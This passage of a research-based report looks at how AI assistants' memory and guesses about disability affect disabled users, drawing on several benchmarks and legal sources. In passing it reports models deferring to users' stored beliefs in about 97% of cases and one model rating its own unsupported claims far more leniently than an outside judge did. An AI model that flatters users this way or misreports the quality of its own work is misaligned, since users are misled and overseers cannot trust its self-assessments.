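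That participant's assistant therefore brought up a fact where it was useless and overlooked one where it mattered. Neither storing more facts nor storing fewer would have fixed both problems.

### Why models overuse memories

Developers can measure overuse more systematically with test questions than with interviews. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. It covers three forms of over-personalization, which means using facts about a user where they don't help: irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user, and near-identical answers to different questions. In one test, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, and the model should leave cooking out of its answer.

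Hu and colleagues tested six models with four memory systems and without any memory. Scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory. Some of that drop was inevitable, since a model without memories can't bring up irrelevant ones, so comparing the memory systems with each other is more informative. On completely unrelated questions, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 with a simple system that looked up related passages and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate one.

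The researchers found several causes:

- The memory systems returned stored facts even when none had much to do with the question.
- The models gave those facts more than twice as much attention, per word fragment, as the question itself.
- Some facts closely resembled the question but were still no help in answering it.

The second finding is suggestive, but attention inside a model is an imperfect guide to what caused its answer. The third explains why better search can't solve the whole problem. Suppose a user who loves camping asks what "camping" means in a video game. A search for related memories will find the user's love of camping, and the assistant still has to leave it out of the answer.

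Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. The methods that most reduced overuse often made the model worse at recalling facts it needed. The tested models are old, and the test questions weren't about disability, so the study is better evidence about what causes such mistakes than about how often current assistants make them.

### Leakage between topics

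In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for what they call cross-domain leakage, in which a memory about one part of life inappropriately affects an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53%. They also tested whether models used memories that would help.

| Model | Leaked between topics | Missed or only partly used a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
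| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o leaked little, but it missed or only partly used helpful memories in more than half the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both measures, so a model can avoid misusing memories without ignoring them.

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, so the median of 53% isn't an estimate of everyday failures. People then checked that the combinations were realistic. When the researchers shuffled the memories among the questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Each model also answered every leakage question three times and failed if any answer was bad. For a model that failed 53% of cases, the failure rate for a single answer could be anywhere from about 22% to 53%.

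In one common type of failure, similar to the researcher's trouble with clients, the model applied the user's own traits to someone else in a similar situation. The failure rate for this type of case was 45%. For example, a wheelchair user who asks for hiking routes for a visiting brother could be given only wheelchair-accessible routes.

In a separate part of the test, models deferred to users' stored beliefs in a median of about 97% of cases, although the questions called for an objective answer. An assistant that remembers a user's belief that they will never manage a job interview might therefore repeat it as advice.

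Filtering reduced leakage but made assistants fail more often to use helpful memories. When a separate language model chose which memories to pass on, average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while these failures rose from 19% to 27%. A strict filter based on similarity of meaning eliminated leakage but raised the failures from 20% to 97%.

A similarity filter would work especially poorly for access needs. "Uses a screen reader" barely resembles "explain this sales chart", yet it should affect how the assistant writes the explanation. An access need about the form of answers applies to nearly every question, even though it resembles almost none of them, so the assistant should store it separately and always have it available.

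In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with stored facts sorted under headings such as health, finance and schedule, instead of in one long list. The best version, which could add its own headings, reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points from 56.2%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Deference to stored beliefs hardly changed.

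The method worked best when each fact clearly belonged under one heading, but facts about a disability often don't. Wheelchair use might go under health, but it also matters for travel, housing and dinner plans. A heading for access needs might work better, though Hannoon and colleagues didn't test one.

### Relevance and provenance

Interview participants used two tests to judge whether an assistant should have brought up a stored fact. The first, which two participants described, was whether the fact was relevant to the current question.

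The second is provenance, meaning that the assistant says where it learned the fact and why it is using it now. Only one participant asked for this. For example, when the assistant suggests a café without steps, it could add, "You mentioned last month that you use a wheelchair." The user could then correct the assistant if the question was for someone else.

The interviewer also proposed a control on each message to choose whether the assistant remembers it. Of the eight participants who discussed the idea, four declined it. One said they couldn't define in advance when a fact would matter, because that depends on questions they haven't asked yet. Taheri and colleagues treat this as the reason such controls fail.

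It is a good argument, but the other three had different reasons. One rarely noticed when ChatGPT saved something and didn't expect to use the control. Another was content with things as they were, and the third didn't want the assistant to remember them at all.

The argument also works better against a "remember this" button than against a "forget this" button. People often know at once that they want something kept out of later conversations, so the second button doesn't require them to predict the future. One participant who thought finer controls would be overwhelming still wanted the assistant to forget questions about gynecological health.

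### Health details that ChatGPT saved

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks it to.

Two studies of real memories suggest otherwise, at least for the older system of saved entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found 7,051 memory entries from 766 of these users and concluded that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of the entries without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 users. According to Taheri and colleagues, the system had created 96% of those entries unprompted, and 35% of the users had health information in memory.

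The 95% figure is probably somewhat too high. Zaman and Hoque searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember this", allowing for misspellings. A user who wrote "I'm blind, so never give me tables" would count as not having asked, although most people would expect an assistant to keep following that instruction.

Their estimate of how many entries concerned health is less certain. A language model found health information in 41% of entries, but most of this was age, gender or occupation that users had given as context. The same model gave 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text without personal health data, so only 18% would contain such data. It still classified 135 entries as revealing a stigmatized condition and 125 as describing symptoms.

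ChatGPT also recorded temporary problems as lasting traits. In one example, with identifying details changed, it wrote that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Similarly, someone with a broken wrist might ask for recipes they can cook with one hand and still be getting them a year later.

Remembered health details can also be useful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman who asked which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results the woman had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed with the addition.

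A strict ban on remembering health details would prevent that, but it might also stop the assistant from remembering that someone is blind, which several interview participants wanted it to do. Storing "wants text that works with a screen reader" instead of "blind" reveals a little less, though anyone who reads it can guess that the user is blind.

### Current memory controls

ChatGPT's memory has changed since those studies collected their data. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. The process can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. It might also update a memory of an injured wrist if the user mentions that it has healed.

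The main controls, as OpenAI describes them, are:

| Control | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Lets users read and correct what ChatGPT remembers, and choose which topics it brings up and when | Shows highlights, not every detail |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces later references to a fact | Doesn't delete the original source |
| Sources | Can list the chats, memories or files behind an answer, and may let users mark one as not relevant | May omit some factors |
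| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off | Leaves past chats in place |
| Temporary chat | Creates no memories while it remains temporary | The personalized version still uses existing ones |

Sources nearly pass the provenance test, but they appear as a list below the answer rather than as an explanation within it. A user can see that an old chat influenced the reply, but not why.

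The summary may also be harder to check than the old list. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, ChatGPT no longer displayed individual entries by default, though users could switch back to the older system. One blind participant in the interviews regularly asks assistants what information they have, finds about 90% of it right, and corrects the rest. This routine works less well if the user sees only highlights.

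When a user asks an assistant not to mention something about their disability again, the assistant should stop bringing it up but continue to accommodate the need. One participant was tired of warnings that some action might affect their Social Security benefits, which they already knew. Someone who asks an assistant to stop mentioning their wheelchair probably still wants restaurants without steps.

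Gemini and Claude also carry information between conversations, but published descriptions of Claude's memory conflict. Zaman and Hoque say it relies mainly on files and instructions that users manage, while Pulipaka and colleagues say it extracts memories at the end of each session. According to Zaman and Hoque, Gemini's memory connects with other Google services, so a health question in a chat could interact with the user's calendar or email.

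### Acting on a stated need

Taheri and colleagues propose that an assistant organize what users disclose around the needs they state. For example, it would recognize "no steps" as an access need, confirm it, and respect it for as long as it applied. Storing "no steps" is more precise than storing "wheelchair user", since some wheelchair users can manage a step or two.

They also want assistants to check each answer against the user's stated limits before sending it. This check would have caught both the suggested walk and the warning about standing. But the assistant shouldn't simply delete a warning that conflicts with a limit. If a medicine can lower blood pressure and cause dizziness, someone who can't stand may still feel faint when a caregiver sits them up in bed. The assistant could rewrite the warning to say so.

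This check wouldn't stop the bottle cap reminders, because they don't conflict with anything. To avoid them, the assistant could use most remembered needs only to rule out bad suggestions and choose a suitable format, without mentioning them. But when a need changes the substance of an answer, the assistant should say so. "I left out two restaurants with steps" is enough, and it lets a user who is booking for someone else ask for the full list.

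The assistant also needs to say what it hasn't confirmed. Remembering that a user needs step-free access is little use if the assistant guesses which restaurants have steps. One participant went to check places that ChatGPT had called accessible and found that some weren't.

Taheri and colleagues' advice not to ask about disability has weaker support. No participant suggested that assistants should ask. One was uncomfortable with profiling questions, but another would have answered them. These participants also knew how to describe what they needed, which not every user does.

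An assistant can help without asking about a diagnosis. It can ask, "Would you like the figures in a list or in sentences?" Anyone can answer that, and the assistant doesn't have to store a trait it has only guessed.

Whether a model follows these rules depends partly on its training. One participant preferred better training to more controls. Developers could reward models for using memories well.

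### One general assistant or several specialized ones

Taheri and colleagues argue for one general assistant that reliably acts on the needs users state. A participant with a spinal cord injury made the same case, predicting "4 billion versions of ChatGPT" because everyone's abilities differ. People with multiple disabilities are another reason to prefer a general assistant. One participant has been blind since birth and recently became hard of hearing, so an assistant for blind people that relied entirely on speech might not work for this participant.

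But specialized tools have a privacy advantage that the proposal overlooks. Someone who opens an app for blind people has already conveyed their main access need, so the app doesn't have to store anything about them. Its designers can also make choices that would annoy most sighted users, such as keeping every answer to a sentence or two. VIA-Agent, built for blind users, helped them finish walking and search tasks faster than a general assistant did.

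However, a tool labeled as specialized may still not adapt to its users' disabilities. Be My AI, for example, usually responded to blind users as if they could see. A specialized tool can also use a general model with special instructions, as VIA-Agent does.

Three of the five blind or low-vision participants used general chatbots alongside services such as Be My Eyes, Seeing AI or Aira. The participant with the bottle cap reminders instead uses one assistant for business and another for personal life. They would rather explain something again than untangle facts that an assistant has wrongly connected. Their diet persona shows that a separate name isn't enough without separate memories.

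A specialized tool makes the most sense when a task needs different timing or equipment, such as giving live directions on a street. For letters, spreadsheets and most other questions, a general assistant that follows a short list of the user's needs should work just as well, and it will usually get the newest models first. Users could keep that list themselves and copy it between products, so they wouldn't have to explain everything again or give each company their whole history.

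## Assistants that guess at a disability

A user who never mentions a disability can still show signs of one. For example, an assistant might conclude that a user is dyslexic because they misspell common words and keep asking for shorter answers.

### The case for guessing

People can't ask for an adaptation they have never heard of. Someone who has always found reading tiring may assume that everyone does, and not think to ask a chatbot to limit each paragraph to one idea. *When Can Accessibility Help?* (2021) argues that phones should recommend accessibility features based on how people use them, because phones now have so many features that awareness campaigns are not enough on their own.

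Other users have a disability but no diagnosis. Rello, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting risk of dyslexia with an online gamified test*, point out that dyslexia is harder to spot in Spanish than in English because Spanish spelling follows pronunciation closely. Spanish speakers with dyslexia mostly find out they might have it by failing at school. Many adults with ADHD are also undiagnosed.

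Users who know what they need can get tired of explaining it. A blind person who uses ChatGPT, a bank's chatbot and an airline's chatbot has to explain their needs again to each one.

These are good reasons to guess, provided that the guesses are usually right or do little harm when they are wrong.

### Clues in spelling, speech and chat histories

*A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015) reports that dyslexic people's spelling errors differ from other people's. It draws on 2,654 errors in English texts by dyslexic children, including "arround", "mis understanding" and "alot". But many people who write "alot" aren't dyslexic, and the research was meant to produce spelling exercises, not a way to detect dyslexia. A phone may also have corrected a user's text before it reaches a chatbot, and the user may be writing in a second language or typing on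 a bus.

*Dyslexia and Dysgraphia prediction* (2020) used recordings of 69 people reading aloud, 41 of whom had a dyslexia diagnosis. Researchers marked the recordings by hand for features such as errors and backtracking, and the best program classified about 90% of the readers correctly. A voice assistant would rarely have such recordings, because its users often talk to it but seldom read it a set text.

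An uploaded hearing test or prescription for an ADHD drug can indicate a condition more explicitly, but the user may be asking on behalf of a parent or child.

Repeated requests are probably the most useful clue, because they show what the user wants even when the reason is unknown. Someone who has asked for a shorter answer three times today probably wants the next one short too, whether they have ADHD or are in a hurry.

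A long chat history can reveal traits that the user never stated. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to remove messages in which users stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then used the same model to predict each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. It correctly predicted the country of 95% of Indian users and the gender of 89% of men. For half the users whose gender or country it predicted correctly, the first 5% of the history was enough.

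It was much less accurate for people who didn't fit its default guesses. It identified only half the women as women, often because it treated questions about programming or finance as a sign that the user was a man. It placed only 53% of Pakistani users in Pakistan, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that deleting a stated diagnosis from a user's history might not keep the diagnosis private, although they didn't test disability. The results also suggest that a disability detector might recognize a dyslexic student who makes misspellings typical of dyslexia but overlook a dyslexic lawyer who runs everything through a spellchecker.

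### The dispute over detecting screen readers

Screen-reader use is a much stronger clue to a disability than spelling. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the accessibility organization WebAIM, reports that 94.8% of 1,780 users surveyed in July and August 2026 said they used a screen reader because of a disability. But some screen-reader users can see. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results*, from 2019, nearly a quarter of respondents relied at least partly on what was visible on the screen. When an app detects a screen reader, the user therefore almost certainly has an access need, but any specific diagnosis is only probable.

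Websites have no approved way to detect screen readers, but some unofficial methods work. *Broken Access* (2026) confirmed that a site can detect ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension, by checking which extensions a visitor has installed. The researchers warn that attackers could use this to single out blind people. This method would find very few of them, though, since only one respondent to the 2026 survey named ChromeVox as their main desktop screen reader.

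Phone apps can detect screen readers much more easily than websites can. *Am I Vision Impaired?*, a 2014 blog post, raised this as a complication for people who objected only to detection on the web. A chatbot's phone app could use the same detection to adapt its answers.

In 2014, 78.4% of respondents to WebAIM's survey of screen-reader users were very or somewhat comfortable with letting websites detect their screen reader, and 86.5% were comfortable with it if it made the site more accessible. By 2019, those figures had fallen to 62.5% and 72.9%. In both years, disabled respondents were more comfortable with detection than other respondents, who were mainly testers. The published results of the 2026 survey don't cover detection, although 91.8% of respondents reported using AI to help them online.

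The 2014 result shocked Marco Zehe, a blind accessibility engineer at the browser maker Mozilla. In *why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing*, he argues that most respondents hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. For him, the web was the one place he could go without a white cane or guide dog showing that he was blind. He also expected developers to send screen-reader users to stripped-down versions of their sites. Nearly 30% of respondents seldom or never used such versions in 2014, and 45.4% seldom or never did in 2019.

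*On Screen Reader Detection* (Roselli, 2014) adds that companies would misread the statistics. A site that was hard to use with a screen reader would get few blind visitors, and its owner could cite the low number as a reason not to fix it.

Some of these fears came true on phones. *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission*, a National Federation of the Blind blog post by Karl Belanger, describes how Amazon's app hid its new Alexa button from anyone running the VoiceOver screen reader. Facebook hid its avatar designer in the same way in 2020. Belanger also gives examples of detection that helps. Zoom, for instance, sends chat messages and notices of who has joined a meeting straight to the screen reader.

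Belanger proposes a permission prompt like the one for location, and users could later revoke the permission. This fits the position of W3C, the web's main standards body. Its *Web Platform Design Principles* (2023) is a guide for people who design web features, and Roselli quotes a passage from the 2020 release that tells them not to let sites detect assistive technology without the user's consent.

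An AI assistant that guesses a user has a disability would do well to ask before adapting. With permission, it could name buttons instead of describing their color, and the user wouldn't have to explain anything. It shouldn't hide its image tools because of the guess, since a blind person may want to make a birthday card.

### When most flags are wrong

Spelling gives an assistant only a probability that someone is dyslexic, and that probability depends heavily on how common dyslexia is among its users. Here is an illustration with invented but plausible figures. Suppose 10% of users are dyslexic, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users:

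| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not dyslexic | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The detector classifies 89% of users correctly, but only 80 of the 170 people it flags (47%) are dyslexic. Users without dyslexia outnumber dyslexic users nine to one, so even a low error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones.

The same arithmetic makes the reading-aloud result less impressive, because more than half the people in that study were dyslexic. One program in the study correctly flagged 88% of the dyslexic people and, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged about 8% of the others. If it kept those rates in a group where one person in ten was dyslexic, only about 54% of the people it flagged would be dyslexic.

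To screen for dyslexia, Rello and colleagues had 3,644 Spanish-speaking children and teenagers play a 15-minute game with 32 language exercises, such as finding a "d" among similar letters or correcting a misspelled word. Of these players, 392 had a dyslexia diagnosis. The program flagged exactly 1,000 players, of whom 316 (32%) had a diagnosis. The paper reports this share as about 79%, which would be right only if half the players were dyslexic.

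Some of the other 684 may have been dyslexic without knowing it, so the true share could be higher. The researchers also chose to accept many false alarms because they thought it much worse to miss a dyslexic child than to send a child without dyslexia to a specialist. That makes sense for a screening test, since the specialist can correct the mistake. An assistant has no specialist to check its guesses, and it would normally have much weaker evidence than 32 exercises designed to reveal dyslexia.

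### Shorter paragraphs or fewer details

Whether a 47% chance is good enough depends on what the assistant does with it. Suppose shorter paragraphs are worth 3 points to a dyslexic reader and cost any other reader 1 point, because the text seems choppy. For every 17 flagged users, 8 gain and 9 lose, so the average effect is:

(8 × 3 − 9 × 1) / 17 = +0.9 points

Now suppose the assistant leaves out details instead. Dyslexic readers again gain 3 points because they have less to read, but the others lose 10, because the missing detail might be a deadline or a step in restoring a database:

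(8 × 3 − 9 × 10) / 17 = −3.9 points

In general, an adaptation that brings a benefit B to people who need it and a harm C to people who don't is worth making when the chance that the guess is right exceeds C / (B + C). That threshold is 25% for the shorter paragraphs and 77% for the missing details. The 47% chance and the 32% chance from the language game are both high enough to justify the shorter paragraphs but too low to justify the missing details.

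The points are invented, but there is a reason for the gap between the two thresholds. Readers can notice and undo a change of form far more easily than they can find and recover a missing detail.

The calculation also overstates the case for leaving things out, because it assumes that every dyslexic reader benefits. Dyslexic readers need details such as deadlines as much as anyone, and if omitting those details hurts them more than the shorter text helps, the assistant should not make the change even when it has guessed correctly.

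An assistant may not need a detector to decide who gets shorter paragraphs. With 10% of users gaining 3 points each, using them for everyone is worthwhile as long as the other 90% lose less than a third of a point each. A loss that small seems likely for most everyday answers.

### Acting silently, offering or asking

An assistant that suspects a need can simply adapt. This is fine for small changes of form but a bad way to change substance. For example, Amazon hid its Alexa button from VoiceOver users, who had no sign that it existed unless they opened the app with VoiceOver off or heard about it from someone else.

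An assistant should offer larger changes rather than make them unasked. If it says "I can also give you this as numbered steps," the user learns of an option they may not have known about, and the assistant doesn't have to mention dyslexia. In a test described in *When Can Accessibility Help?*, people saw recommendations only after finishing their tasks. An assistant could likewise answer first and make the offer afterward. Offers quickly get annoying, so it shouldn't repeat one that the user has ignored.

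Asking "Are you dyslexic?" is usually a mistake. The user may not know, and may be offended that a chatbot has diagnosed them from their spelling. Asking what kind of answer they want is better, but it still delays the answer, so the assistant should only do it when a wrong guess could hurt someone. If a user seems to be blind and wants to fry something, the assistant could ask whether they'd like a method that doesn't depend on seeing the oil.

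When users raise the subject themselves, for example by asking whether they might be dyslexic, the assistant can explain the signs and suggest a screening test. According to Rello and colleagues, more than 200,000 people have used the online tool based on their method. Unlike someone who asks for a recipe, those people wanted an assessment.

### One guess leads to another

Even without a detector, language models invent things about their users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured this with a test called MirageBench. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, typically a job and a hobby or two. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four types:

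- Grounded claims repeat what the user said.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further.
- Stereotyped claims rely on what people in that job or group are supposedly like.
- Fabricated claims have no basis at all.

The last two types made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims, averaging 41.6%. Fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping.

The share of unsupported claims varied with the task. It was 57.8% for describing a stranger's apartment from their job and hobbies, which nobody can do without making things up, and 27% for choosing birthday gifts, where a stated hobby helps. Explaining a sales chart requires no claims about the user. These figures therefore don't mean that four in ten of a chatbot's everyday remarks about its users are unfounded.

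The models did far better when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer and give their evidence, with only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences wrong. So a model may be able to recognize a weak guess when asked to justify it, but still make the same guess while writing a letter. Developers could require the assistant to justify a guess before acting on it. But they shouldn't choose a model by how well it grades itself. Qwen3-8B judged only 13% of its own claims to be unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the separate judge put the share at 48.7%, the highest.

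Guesses also accumulate in memory. In a small trial with two fictional users, GPT-5.5's stored inferences grew from an average of 18.5 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. The prompt told the models to keep what they had stored, which partly explains the growth. More worryingly, Sun and colleagues never saw a model withdraw an inference because the user later contradicted it. They didn't test inferences about disability, but a guess that a user has dyslexia, based on one hurried message, might last just as long.

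They recommend labeling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without evidence. Labels would also make it easier to show users the guesses and let them correct mistakes. Some disabled people already correct what assistants remember about them. A sensible rule would be for the assistant to forget a guessed disability when the conversation ends, unless the user has confirmed it.

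Once a model treats someone as disabled, it may make other assumptions about them. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models questions about subjects such as finance and healthcare, with and without a mention of a disability. They told the models to guess the writer's gender, income, education and cultural background, and whether the writer lived in a city. Qwen 2.5 72B guessed in 97% of cases when the question mentioned a disability, while Phi 4 Mini mostly declined.

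Mentioning a disability made little difference to how often most models guessed, but it changed what they guessed. Ministral 8B guessed a low income for 40.7% of people who mentioned a mobility impairment, and Llama 3.2 3B did so for 93.2%. Qwen 2.5 72B guessed a low income for at most 17.6% of people with any one disability. Llama 3.3 70B guessed that people with sensory and cognitive disorders were men only 15.3% of the time.

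The models are old and several are tiny. The prompt also required a guess and offered only two options for each trait, so the results show associations that a model might never act on. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, but an assistant that wrongly decided a user had a mobility impairment and then assumed they were poor might leave the better hotels out of its suggestions, and the user wouldn't know why.

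### European law on guessed disabilities

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a disability as health data, which can include an assistant's guess that a user has one. Article 9 forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. For a chatbot, the most likely exception is explicit consent, which a user doesn't give just by continuing to chat.

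Zaman and Garimella repeat an argument by legal scholars that the GDPR offers almost no protection against inferred data. For sensitive traits, that now looks too pessimistic, because the EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly:

- In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner was processing of sensitive data, because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation.
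- In a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority in 2023, it held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.
- In a German case about online pharmacies in 2024, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

On this reading, a company that labels a user "probably dyslexic" is processing health data even if the user isn't dyslexic.

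What counts as a label is less clear. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board on targeting social media users treat sorting people into sensitive categories as processing sensitive data, even when the category is wrong, but don't treat every isolated clue that way. An assistant that shortens its paragraphs after a badly spelled message, and doesn't record why, probably carries less legal risk than one that stores a suspected condition. Storing only the user's need may not avoid the problem, since a note about a screen reader still suggests blindness.

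In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in an AI system even though the developer tried to keep it out. A feature built to guess at disabilities would have trouble qualifying.

The EU's AI Act limits what a company can do with the guess. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a mental health chatbot that exploits users' intellectual disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

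Wrongly shortening someone's paragraphs falls far short of that. But the ban could cover an assistant that worked out a user struggled with long documents and then steered them into an expensive loan by burying the terms in a long document.

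## Measuring how models treat disabled users

Developers can test whether a model treats disabled users well by having disabled people read its answers and mark the harmful ones, as Microsoft did for DisaBench. They can also ask the same question with and without mentioning a disability and have software compare the answers, as the AccessEval test does.

### What DisaBench counts as harm

Kim and colleagues began with five online workshops for more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. Participants and professional safety testers listed the ways AI models had failed them, and a smaller group turned the list into twelve categories. Disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognize as a harm.

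The table gives an example of each, some of them invented for illustration.

| Category | Example of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Tells a blind cook to touch a hot pan to check an egg |
| Lost opportunities | Talks someone out of requesting an accommodation at work |
| Identity | Urges an autistic user to mask |
| Dehumanization | Describes disabled people as a burden |
| Stereotyping and mocking | Agrees that amputation leaves people "less than whole" |
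| Erasure | Ignores a disability that matters to the question |
| Quality of service | Gets vaguer once the user mentions a disability |
| Pity and glorification | Calls a wheelchair user brave for going shopping |
| Reinforcing neurodivergent patterns | Keeps feeding a research binge that is costing the user sleep |
| Reinforcing mental health spirals | Lists every danger outdoors for someone afraid to leave home |
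| Denial of rights | Argues that people with visual impairments shouldn't vote |
| Digital strain | Buries a user who has trouble processing text in a very long reply |

The fearful user's case is awkward because the user asked for a list of everything that could go wrong, and providing one is harmful by DisaBench's standard. A better answer would probably name a few realistic risks, say how unlikely they are, and ask what made going out feel unsafe. But a test that only labels answers harmful or safe can't show whether a model gave that kind of answer or refused.

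### One answer in four

DisaBench has 175 prompts, of which 81 are ordinary questions and 94 are adversarial, such as a request for reasons people with learning disabilities shouldn't teach. Kim and colleagues put them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which gave 525 responses. Two of four annotators, who had personal experience of disability, labeled each response without knowing which model wrote it. A fifth person settled their disagreements.

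In the final labels, 23.6% of responses were harmful, ranging from 16.0% for Phi-4 to 32.0% for Llama. The rate was 13.9% for ordinary questions overall, but 30.3% for those seeking advice about work and money.

Prompts that annotators rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness produced harmful answers 17% of the time, compared with 51% for prompts rated 3.8. Safety training had apparently taught the models to recognize the most harmful requests but not milder ones.

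Harm was also more common in answers about vision (37.3%) than in those about neurodiversity and learning (17.5%). The gap appeared for each model and in nine of the ten categories that could be compared. It doesn't prove that the models treated blind people worse, because the two groups of prompts contained different questions. Only 26 of the 175 prompts began as variations of one question across several disabilities.

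Two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech detector, caught 1% and 2% of the harmful responses, or at most three responses each. Both look for abusive language, and an instruction to touch a hot pan contains none. This result is a good reason not to rely on such filters, but it is weak evidence about how a language model given the twelve categories would perform.

Other research suggests that language models would do better than the classifiers but still miss a lot. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that both kinds of system rated ableist comments (those demeaning to disabled people) as less toxic than disabled people did, though the language models came closer when asked specifically about ableism. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested how well four language models recognized hostility toward autistic people. The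 models relied on keywords, while human annotators also considered who was speaking and what effect the words might have.

### Why the annotators disagreed

DisaBench's annotators often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters of each response agreed in 382 of 525 cases (72.8%). They used the "harmful" label about 26% of the time, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 61.2% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.728 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612) = 0.30, close to the average of 0.31 that Kim and colleagues report. Kappa for pity was only 0.09.

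They interpret this as real disagreement within the disability community about what counts as harm. Annotators following the same instructions agreed much more on physical harm and stereotyping, so vague guidelines can't be the whole explanation. Each annotator also gave the highest ratings to the prompts closest to their own disability.

But changing a single label could change the pity figure a lot, because the category has only 11 prompts and 33 responses. Suppose both raters called 25 responses safe and one harmful, and disagreed on the other seven. They would have agreed 79% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.10, because harmful labels were so rare that chance alone would produce most of the agreement. If they had agreed that one of those seven was harmful, kappa would have been 0.29.

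Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in how strict the annotators are. When the four annotators rated the prompts on a five-point scale, they ranked the categories almost identically, but one annotator's typical rating was 2 and another's was 4. Two people like that would agree on which of two answers is more pitying but disagree about which answers to call harmful.

A single unusual rater can also have a large effect on agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all gave the same label to 62% of items. In the next round, which included a newcomer, full agreement fell to 39%, mainly because the newcomer's labels differed from everyone else's. With only four annotators, DisaBench can't show whether an unusual label reflects a view many disabled people share or one person's reading of the instructions.

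*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five sources of labeling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five can affect an agreement score in the same way. Asking people to label the same items again a few weeks later would help separate them, because a rater who gives the same answer twice probably means it, while one who keeps changing answers is adding noise.

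*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) shows how much repeated labeling can reveal. Its annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity and hardly agreed. When two of them scored the texts again, the correlation between their new scores was 0.678. Each annotator's second scores correlated less with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419) than with the other's second scores, so much of the original disagreement was noise. DisaBench's annotators probably disagreed because of both noise and real differences of opinion, but they didn't repeat their labels, so the proportions are unknown.

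The headline harm rate of 23.6% depends on the fifth rater, who called 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful. The rate would be 12.8% if every disputed response counted as safe, and 40% if every one counted as harmful. The fifth rater had expertise in safety testing but no experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose disability matched the question. Relying on this rater to settle disputes is odd in a test based on the idea that experience of disability is necessary.

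None of the annotators, who included all of the paper's authors, was Deaf or hard of hearing. The 30.0% harm rate for hearing and speech therefore reflects hearing people's judgment of what would harm a Deaf user.

### AccessEval's paired questions

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) avoid some of these problems by comparing answers instead of judging each one alone. They had GPT-4o write 234 neutral questions on six subjects, then paired each question with nine versions that each add a different type of disability, making 2,106 pairs. One pair consists of a question about what to know before going on a cruise and the same question for a traveler with a mobility impairment.

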